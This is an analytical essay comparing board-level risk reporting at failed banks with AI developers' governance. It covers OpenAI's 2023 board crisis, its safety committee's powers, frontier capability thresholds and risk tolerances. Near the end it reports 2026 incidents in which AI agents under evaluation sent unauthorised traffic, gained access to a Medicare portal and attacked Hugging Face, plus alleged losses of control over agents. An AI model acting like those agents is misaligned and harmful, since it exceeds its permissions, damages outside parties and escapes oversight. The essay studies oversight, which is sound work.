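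Something similar happened with liquidity. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own stress test. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short of what it would need to get through 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Managers took some real steps to close the gap, such as borrowing more from a federal lender to banks. In October they also changed two of the test's assumptions, which cut the calculated 30-day need by about $8 billion and $5 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to review them the following year. The Federal Reserve later could not establish the managers' intent from the bank's governance papers, even though it had legal access to the files.

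The directors received their first substantive report of the year on falling deposits in November 2022, although the test had been showing shortfalls since the summer. The papers for January and February 2023 gave more detail and mentioned persistent breaches, but gave no sign that directors were thinking more about the restructuring the bank announced on 8 March. The directors were meeting often enough. Banking Dive reports, citing the bank's shareholder documents, that the risk committee had more than doubled its meetings, to 18.

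The bank also stopped giving outside readers an economic value measure that it had disclosed for a decade, omitting it from its final annual report on 24 February 2023, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*. On 8 March, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected to lose over $100 billion more on the morning of 10 March, and the Californian regulator closed it.

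Silicon Valley Bank then had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's list shows that thirteen concerned technology, data or information security, and six, all from November 2021, concerned liquidity. Only one concerned interest-rate risk modelling, and supervisors issued it on 15 November 2022, less than four months before the bank failed. In the accompanying letter, the Federal Reserve (2022) warned that unreliable modelling impaired the board's ability to make sound decisions.

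A long list can therefore also mislead a board. Directors working through this one could have spent more time on computer access than on bonds. The Federal Reserve found that the directors often treated findings as a compliance exercise. Supervisors were also slow. They rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, and they spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required improvements but had not delivered it when the bank failed.

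The reforms improved measurement. Lehman's stress test left out the assets most likely to cause losses, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's test showed large shortfalls months before the bank collapsed, even though supervisors thought some of its assumptions were too mild. But the results took too long to reach the full board, and managers changed the test before they had fixed the problem.

### What the board papers alone could reveal

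For someone who has only the board and committee papers, the four failures are not equally easy to find.

| Failure | Examples | Could a reader detect it from the papers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured the risk | Lehman's property in stress tests; RBS's knowledge of ABN AMRO | Sometimes, if the reader knows the business well enough to see what is missing |
| The total was lost in aggregation | UBS's subprime investments | Rarely, because no paper contains the total |
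| A warning arrived and nobody acted effectively | Lehman's risk limits; economic value at Silicon Valley Bank | Usually, by comparing papers over several months |
| The report was misleading | Repo 105; Silicon Valley Bank's changed assumptions | Seldom, although a sudden improvement is a clue |

Inaction is the easiest to detect because it leaves a pattern. Suppose a pack shows an exposure of 110 against a limit of 100, and the next shows 110 against a limit of 120. The coloured mark has gone from red to green, but the risk is the same. A reader who kept the earlier pack can notice this without knowing anything about property or bonds.

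At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk committee's papers would have shown the breaches of the economic value limit, but the full board's papers probably would not have. Anyone who asks a company for "the board papers" and receives only the full board's pack could wrongly conclude that nobody had raised such an issue.

A changed assumption may appear as an unexplained improvement. If a bank's interest-rate risk falls sharply in April but its bond holdings don't, a careful reader will ask why. The explanation will be in the model's documentation, which is unlikely to be in the board pack. Repo 105 would have been harder to spot, because the quarter-end balance sheet really did show fewer assets. At UBS, a reader would have had to combine the positions of separate units and recognise that they depended on the same mortgages, which the bank itself had not managed to do.

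### Would surviving banks look any better?

Investigators wrote all of these accounts after a disaster, when they knew which risk had caused it and could search the records for warnings about it. Banks that survived may have raised limits, missed exposures and changed assumptions just as often, but nobody examined their records as closely.

Suppose that five out of 100 banks failed. Managers had raised a limit after breaching it at all five, but also at 30 of the 95 banks that survived. Of the 35 banks with this warning sign, five failed, or about 14%. The sign is informative, since only 5% of all the banks failed, but six out of seven banks that showed it survived.

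No published study seems to have compared the board papers of failed banks with those of similar banks that survived. ASIC's review comes closest, and it supports the objection, because the companies whose managers often went outside the board's risk appetite had not collapsed. Silicon Valley Bank is evidence against it, because the bank had far more open supervisory findings than its peers. But that is one bank, and the findings measure what supervisors criticised, not what directors read.

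Some of the official conclusions also rely on how things turned out. The FSA inferred from RBS's many poor decisions that its management, governance and culture probably had deeper faults. That is plausible, but a bank that made the same decisions in a luckier year might have escaped the criticism. The Swiss commission was more careful about UBS, accepting that some decisions by the board and senior managers looked wrong in retrospect but "were justified at the time".

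People who read the files before the failure sometimes reached the wrong answer too. In August 2022 supervisors downgraded Silicon Valley Bank's governance rating, but agreed that its safety and soundness did not appear to be under threat. Outsiders had even less information. Of the 24 stock analysts the Federal Reserve counted, 23 rated the shares "buy" or "hold" on 1 March 2023.

Hindsight distorts a judgment less when the judgment relies on the company's own standard from the time. Lehman had told its regulator that it could not exceed its limit, and then raised the limit when a deal required it. A reader in December 2007, before the bankruptcy, could have seen that contradiction and reasonably concluded that the limit did not constrain Lehman, but not that Lehman would fail within a year.

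The same caution applies to AI developers. If investigators open a deployment file only after a model has caused harm, they will probably find an objection that someone overruled. To know whether that objection should have stopped the deployment, they would also need files from releases that went well that show how often staff raised similar objections and what the company did about them.

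## What OpenAI's board knew in 2023, and what has changed since

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, as ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup* reports. None of the company's models had caused a disaster, so the episode is a useful comparison with the bank failures because its papers can be studied without working backwards from a loss. But the facts are harder to establish, since few of the underlying papers are public and several of the main witnesses now compete with Altman or have fallen out with him.

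OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its board was supposed to put the public mission ahead of investors. Four directors removed Sam Altman: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), only D'Angelo kept his seat after Altman returned.

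### What the directors say they were not told

Toner gave her fullest account in a podcast interview in May 2024. In the transcript published in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she says the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She also says Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly know how well those processes worked.

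Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, partly supported the claim about ChatGPT in court in 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". The newspaper connects the board's complaint with the preparations for the launch. If the directors complained beforehand, some must have known the launch was coming, but if they complained afterwards, her testimony fits Toner's. Zilis works for a company owned by Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who brought the case, and has four children with him.

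Even if Toner is right, Altman may not have thought the launch was a matter for the board. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and boards do not normally approve every product. But directors who are meant to judge whether a release serves a public mission can't do so if they hear about it at the same time as everyone else.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before deployment and was not a board of directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who based her account on insiders. According to the summary, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was then preparing, and Toner later learned that it had approved only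 one. He also failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, reportedly through its search engine, Bing.

In recorded testimony for the 2026 trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief in 2023, said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She reportedly also testified that he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a model from the panel's review. Khaleej Times does not mention that example, so anyone relying on it should check the recording.

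| Claim | Who makes it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter | Toner, in an interview, with partial support from Zilis | Emails and board packs from the weeks before the launch |
| The panel had approved one GPT-4 feature, not three | Hagey, from insiders | The panel's approvals and a note of what Altman told the directors |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the panel approved it | Hagey, from insiders | The dates of the test and of the panel's decision |
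| Altman wrongly said lawyers had exempted a model | Murati, reportedly in testimony | The lawyers' advice, or their statement that they gave none |

These claims are easier to check than a general charge of dishonesty, because each is about a specific event that should have left some trace at OpenAI or Microsoft.

### Why the request for documents matters

Toner reportedly discovered the problem with the three features by asking for the documents, although the published summary of Hagey's account says only that she learned of it later. If she did ask, she was looking for the documents meant to support a reassuring statement, as a bank examiner does with a green mark in a board pack.

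This is the most instructive of the four episodes because a director found the error using a power that every director has. She only needed to know which panel gave approval and that it should have a record, so she could find the error without a leak or technical knowledge of GPT-4.

If nobody had asked, the minutes might have accurately recorded that Altman reported three approvals and that the directors raised no objection, even though his report was wrong. Someone reading them years later would have thought the board had been careful and had checked for safety approval.

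Suppose the panel's file contained one approval and unanswered questions about the other two features. The documents would then show that the board had heard something untrue, but not why. Altman might have known that two approvals were missing and misled the board, or he might have misread an update or been told that the remaining approvals were a formality. To choose between these explanations, a reader would need the messages he received before the meeting.

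Asking for the approvals would not have uncovered the test in India. If Microsoft skipped the review, the panel's files might contain nothing about it. A director would need to compare the approvals with a separate list of everywhere the model was running, perhaps from the engineers who operated it. If that list contained ten deployments and the panel had approved nine, the director would see that one lacked approval.

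A board should not have to depend on one director's suspicion, either. If staff had put the panel's decisions beside the proposal in the board pack, all the directors could have seen before the discussion began that two were missing.

### The board's own silence

In autumn 2023 the directors began to hear much more. Toner says two executives told them in October that they could not trust Altman, and sent supporting screenshots and documents. Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), Dario Amodei had also compiled memos about Altman before leaving OpenAI to co-found Anthropic.

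The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. That was understandable, but it gave him no chance to answer the allegations before they voted. Although the directors had complained about withheld information, they were then reluctant to explain the dismissal to the staff, whom they needed to persuade. In Hagey's account, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain it or resign, or the executive team would quit.

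Nearly all the employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. Murati signed it even though she had raised concerns about him, and said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed, and testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction. Toner says many employees supported Altman because they were afraid to oppose him. The letter shows how little support the directors had, but most signatories had probably not seen the evidence.

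### OpenAI's answer

Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair when Altman returned, responded to Toner's interview on the company's behalf. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which worked with an independent committee of the new board and finished in 2024. According to Taylor, the review found that the old board had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. He added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

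Transformer points out that Taylor did not address Toner's specific claims. His list also leaves out statements to the board, which were the subject of the directors' complaint. Toner had said much the same about their motives in December 2023. In *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), she says the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors did not want to slow its work. The review therefore contradicts her less than Taylor's reply suggests.

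When OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024, it attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. It said that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Both findings are compatible with the directors having received wrong information about GPT-4, and also with an honest misunderstanding.

It is unclear from public statements whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that employees, the press and the public could not see "this report", which suggests they thought there was one. OpenAI published a summary of the conclusions, but outsiders can't check whether the lawyers looked at the panel's approvals or the test in India, or what they concluded about them. If the directors received only an oral briefing, even a future board might struggle to reconstruct the reasoning.

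Altman denied the broader accusation under oath on 12 May 2026, disagreeing with testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). His position on the Startup Fund is that he did not benefit from it, according to the summary of Hagey's account. Even if Altman was not dishonest, the directors may have been misinformed, because a chief executive can give his board a wrong answer in good faith.

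### What the trial decided

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the commitment to remain a nonprofit and enriched themselves. He wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust. Nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony and took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year limit for bringing his claims, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

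OpenAI won, but the jury did not reach the merits. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that the directors had been properly informed, and no court has found that Altman lied to them. A decision on the merits might not have settled either question, because Musk's claims were about charitable commitments and money. Altman's statements to the directors about GPT-4 mattered mainly as evidence of his character.

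The trial was still useful because witnesses made some of the accusations under oath. Toner testified about a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight. *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that two former directors and a former safety employee described similar doubts on the same day. This testimony is better evidence than anonymous quotations, but it mainly shows that several people distrusted Altman. The panel's approvals would better show whether he was wrong about the three features.

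### The committee's new powers

OpenAI's safety oversight now has a firmer legal basis. The company could restructure in October 2025 only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object. Both obtained conditions, and California's are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, through a contract between the Foundation and the company. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On such matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

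The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He must receive everything regularly shared with that board, plus any other safety and security information it receives. This access would have been valuable to an outside director in 2022, but the chair won't learn about a launch from the board's information if managers tell the board nothing about it.

The approval right should help more. When the committee has to approve a release, a chief executive can't easily persuade its members that they have already approved it. For approvals given at lower levels, such as those by OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, the committee must still either see the papers or trust a manager's account, and it can't halt a test it hasn't been told about.

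Much also depends on what counts as a safety matter. A manager who considered ChatGPT a small research preview in 2022 might have seen no safety decision to report. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", and has asked it to disclose the wording of the contract. The group also wants to see the September 2024 written consent in which the board set out the committee's authority.

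Delaware set similar conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general also recorded the committee's power to stop a release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that her office must receive advance notice of significant governance changes. Both states gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board.

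The two agreements also give the states some continuing contact with OpenAI. California can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year, and OpenAI must give it timely information about its operations. But when California's attorney general decided not to object, he relied solely on information and representations that OpenAI had asserted were accurate, much as a director relies on a board pack.

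Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, has since given some evidence that it has. Besides the two formal delays he described in court, he said the committee had often asked for more information or data before a final review, which had also delayed models. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the company had not pushed back. These requests look like a regular version of what Toner reportedly did in 2022. But outsiders haven't seen the requests and don't know whether the answers changed the committee's mind.

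Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who does not sit on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He says OpenAI and the rest of the industry are not on track to make the risk acceptable. A director who believes that and has worked on AI safety for years is more likely to notice when an evaluation is missing from the board's papers. He also says outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify, and his appointment gives them little to verify.

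### Who still talks to the committee

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees became public three weeks after Christiano's appointment. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which independently investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. The three addressed their letter of 8 October, which appears in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body.

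The letter warns that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. It asks OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to set clear rules for working with them, and to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor. The three researchers deny leaking to the press. They say Korbak followed OpenAI's existing policies during an investigation, while the company was still writing the policies for it. They also say Balesni worked with the knowledge of directors and senior executives.

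Accounts of the individual dismissals differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of his communications with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. In the letter, she says she had that access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

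OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They also said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and would continue to work with outside assessors. The company generally keeps individual employment matters private, which is reasonable but means outsiders cannot test the claim.

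The committee is in a better position because it could ask for the investigation file, each dated version of the information policy, and Korbak's messages to METR. OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger if a clear rule already prohibited what he sent, and Korbak's would be much stronger if staff wrote the rule afterwards.

The answer also matters to the committee. In 2023 the directors learned a great deal from executives who, Toner says, had not felt comfortable speaking earlier. If employees now believe that contact with outsiders or directors could get them fired, some will keep their warnings to themselves. That could happen even if the three dismissals were justified, because the remaining staff do not know exactly what the dismissed employees did.

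OpenAI announced its outside assessors in November, as the letter had asked, but critics think their access is too narrow. The AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

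### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced the assessors, California sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

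No court has tested these allegations. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responds that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI developer has found. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published, and says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

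The attorney general describes that engagement differently. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, the state that negotiated the committee's powers still has little evidence of how anyone used them. Comparing a dated list of the 80 incidents with the committee's papers for the same months would show how many incidents its members had heard about before the attack on Hugging Face.

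## Risk limits, and what happens when one is broken

Someone at OpenAI had to decide which of those 80 incidents the Safety and Security Committee should hear about. A bank tries to settle such questions before anything goes wrong. Managers turn the board's risk appetite into limits, and when the bank exceeds a limit, staff must tell people with more authority. Limits also let a reader of company records compare what the company intended to do with what it did.

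### How a bank sets a limit

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* in 2013. Under these principles, a bank first works out its risk capacity, the most risk it can take without breaching its legal requirements or its obligations to customers. Its risk appetite is the part of that capacity it is willing to use. Managers then divide the appetite into limits for each business and type of risk.

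The directors of the imaginary bank with the long-term bonds could have arrived at the $100 million limit by deciding that a rise of four percentage points in interest rates must not cost the bank more than $400 million, which allows $100 million for each point. Managers could then have allocated $70 million of the $100 million to the treasury and $20 million to the mortgage business, and kept $10 million in reserve. They could also have set an early-warning trigger at $95 million.

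| Loss if rates rise by one point | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Below $95 million | Treasurer | Report the figure daily |
| $95 million to $100 million | Treasurer | Explain the rise to the chief risk officer that day and stop buying bonds |
| Above $100 million | Chief risk officer | Tell the chief executive and the risk committee's chair within a day, with a written plan to reduce the exposure |
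| Above $100 million for more than five days | Risk committee | Meet, and approve the plan or order a sale |

The amounts and deadlines are illustrative, but the OCC expects something similar of large banks under its heightened standards. Limits should leave managers and directors enough room to reduce risk before the bank's finances are in danger. The board or its risk committee must approve the risk appetite statement at least once a year and receive a report on it at least every quarter. The bank must also have rules on when to tell the board and the OCC about a breach, describe in writing how it will resolve the breach, and hold people accountable. The consequences should reflect how large the breaches are and how often they recur.

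This depends on a chief risk officer who can safely deliver bad news, so the OCC wants the board or its risk committee to control that person's appointment, removal and pay. The bank's risk staff must also tell the directors when their assessment differs significantly from the chief executive's.

These standards cover banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The OCC (2025) has proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, so that the standards would cover only a few banks. The OCC (2026) had not listed a final version among its bulletins by 13 November.

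A bank may have good reasons to raise a limit. The Financial Stability Board accepts that one business may need a higher limit, provided the whole bank stays within its risk appetite. If the mortgage business gives up $10 million of its limit, the treasury's can rise from $70 million to $80 million without changing the total. An examiner can tell this apart from what Lehman did by checking whether another limit was cut by the same amount.

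### Breaches at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse

JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London built up a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The position lost about $6.2 billion in 2012. A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the loss found that the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times from January to April that year, almost three times a day.

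One limit applied to value at risk, which JPMorgan defined as the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one day in 20. In January the office's trades pushed the whole bank over this limit. Senior managers approved a temporary increase, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new model that roughly halved its own figure. JPMorgan reported average value at risk of $67 million for the office in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model, which raised the average for that quarter to $129 million.

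The bank later found a mistake in one of the new model's spreadsheets. To measure how much a rate had changed, the formula divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, dividing the change, 2, by the average, 5, gives the correct answer of 40%. Dividing it by the sum, 10, gives 20%. The error made markets look calmer than they were, and the bank relied on the model before anyone caught it.

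Someone reading the breach log would have seen a serious problem disappear at the end of January, while the traders were still adding to their position. As at Silicon Valley Bank, the apparent improvement came from a change in the calculation. The number of breaches probably made matters worse, because people who receive three warnings a day soon stop treating them as warnings.

Credit Suisse lent heavily to Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, which had borrowed to make very large bets on a few companies' shares. When Archegos defaulted in March 2021, the bank lost about $5.5 billion. The law firm Paul Weiss, which investigated for the bank's board, found that Archegos had persistently breached its limits. In 2020 the bank estimated that it could lose more than ten times the $20 million limit if Archegos defaulted.

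Credit Suisse staff knew about the breach, and a committee responsible for risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020. The committee did not return to the subject until March 2021, less than three weeks before the default. In the meantime, staff tried to persuade Archegos to provide more collateral, but it kept putting them off. Credit Suisse had measured the risk but had not set a date by which Archegos had to provide more collateral or reduce its positions.

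### Are AI developers' thresholds limits?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A company is in breach if its model crosses a threshold and it carries on without the required safeguards. Crossing the threshold is not itself a breach, because a more capable model may be exactly what the company was trying to build. A threshold is therefore closer to the bank's $95 million trigger than to its limit, and how much it constrains the company depends on what the company must do once a model crosses it.

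The strictest example is the "critical" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In cyber operations, a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of possible harm that the company uses to derive its thresholds. Management can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company presents material changes to the framework itself to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than asking it to approve them. The Financial Stability Board found that boards that approve a risk appetite statement tend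 to understand it better than boards that only receive or note one. The committee's approval right over safety matters may allow it to block a change, but it would have to intervene to do so.

Risk is harder to measure at an AI developer than at a bank. OpenAI runs proxy tests for dangerous capabilities and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is a sensible way to use imperfect tests, but careful people could disagree about the same results, and the Financial Stability Board wants limits that are not subjective.

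The error is also hard to estimate. A bank can compare yesterday's forecast with today's loss, but a developer may not find out what its tests missed until someone misuses the model. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it. It promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they are. It has also treated some models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

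The most measurable threshold is for AI that improves AI. A model is at the critical level if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Anyone with the release dates could check this, but only after the model had been above the threshold for months. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator, and gives an alternative definition that requires judging whether a model is a superhuman research scientist.

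At the "high" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model. At the higher "critical" level, it must halt development, but only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary critical of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those would be. OpenAI could therefore end a halt by specifying them.

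In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the critical cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, but described its assessment as preliminary. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal) reports that OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI put the model at the critical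 level, and it began the release two days later.

OpenAI did stop work, at some disadvantage to itself, so the threshold had an effect. It was also reasonable for the company to write the missing standard, but it did so while a valuable model was on hold, which is a bad time to decide how strict a rule should be. An examiner would ask for both versions of the framework, the date of each change, and the company's stated reasons for letting Astra proceed.

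The alert thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are closer to a bank's early warning. The company sets them below its critical capability levels so that it can prepare a response before a model reaches those levels. The September 2025 version defines some of the critical levels by the additional expected harm a model could cause "at severe scale", but does not quantify it.

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy matched each capability threshold with a set of required safeguards. Its board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so in this respect the policy was closer to a bank's risk appetite statement than OpenAI's framework is. But the policy did not state how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place.

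### Probability times harm

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should state the maximum risk they will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. Otherwise a developer sets its tolerance implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it later accepts more risk. None of the twelve developers the paper assessed did well on this.

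Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses its model in an attack that kills 1,000 people. That limit equals 0.1 expected deaths a year. Tests then show that the model's help raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, which crosses a threshold.

| | Few attackers, strong safeguards | More attackers, weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
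| People who try in a year | 2 | 20 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 0.5% | 5% |
| Extra chance of success with the model's help | 1% | 1% |
| Extra chance of an attack in a year | 0.01% | About 1% |
| Expected deaths, at 1,000 per attack | 0.1 | About 10 |

The model has the same capability in both cases, but the developer is exactly at its tolerance in one and about 100 times over it in the other. The capability test helps to fill in only the third row. For the other rows, the developer needs to know how many people might try, how often they would get past its safeguards, and how much damage they would do.

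A risk tolerance should give the probability and the harm separately. A 10% chance of one death and a 1% chance of ten deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but a company might reasonably accept one and refuse the other.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Neither definition includes an acceptable probability. However, OpenAI does estimate the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It may therefore have a table much like this one, which would be among the most valuable papers in a deployment file.

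### Rules that depend on competitors

The Financial Stability Board lets banks refer to common practice when they set limits, but says the limits should not be "strictly based on comparison to peers". Matching the average does not protect a bank if all banks lend recklessly.

Some AI developers tie their requirements to what others do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's new framework allowed it to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said that it would release nothing above "medium risk". To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce any change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

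Those conditions make the clause much less permissive than it first sounds. The weak point is the judgment about overall risk. Suppose a rival's model creates a 2% chance of a serious attack each year, and a second company would add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. The company could judge that increase minor beside the 2%. If five companies reason this way and each adds the same amount, together they add a full percentage point, even though each can truthfully say its own contribution was small.

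Anthropic had made a stronger commitment: it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

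*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a serious case for this, arguing that a company that pauses alone could fall years behind and lose its leading position without reducing the danger. If Anthropic had come to believe this, keeping the pledge would have misled people about what it would do. A weaker rule that a company will follow can be more informative than a strong one it will abandon, as Lehman's "binding" limit showed.

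But the change also removes the stopping point when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Much now depends on whether Anthropic has a significant lead, which outsiders can't easily check. If Anthropic ever carries on because it lacks such a lead, the most important paper in the file will be its assessment of the lead, with the author's name and the date.

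### Two warnings at OpenAI in 2026

The thresholds concern what models can do, whereas the 2026 incidents at OpenAI involved what models had already done and whether a warning reached someone who could act. In one, staff noticed unauthorised traffic from agents in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up, say OpenAI did not understand the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July. In the other, agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and OpenAI reported this to the Australian government in September.

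| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents send unauthorised traffic | Engineers |
| June | Agents gain access to the Medicare portal | Unclear |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to an evaluation and advise that stopping it is unnecessary | Incident responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations after a server crash | At least the staff who restarted them |
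| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Unclear while the attack was under way |
| July | An audit shows what the May traffic meant | The people who carried out the audit |
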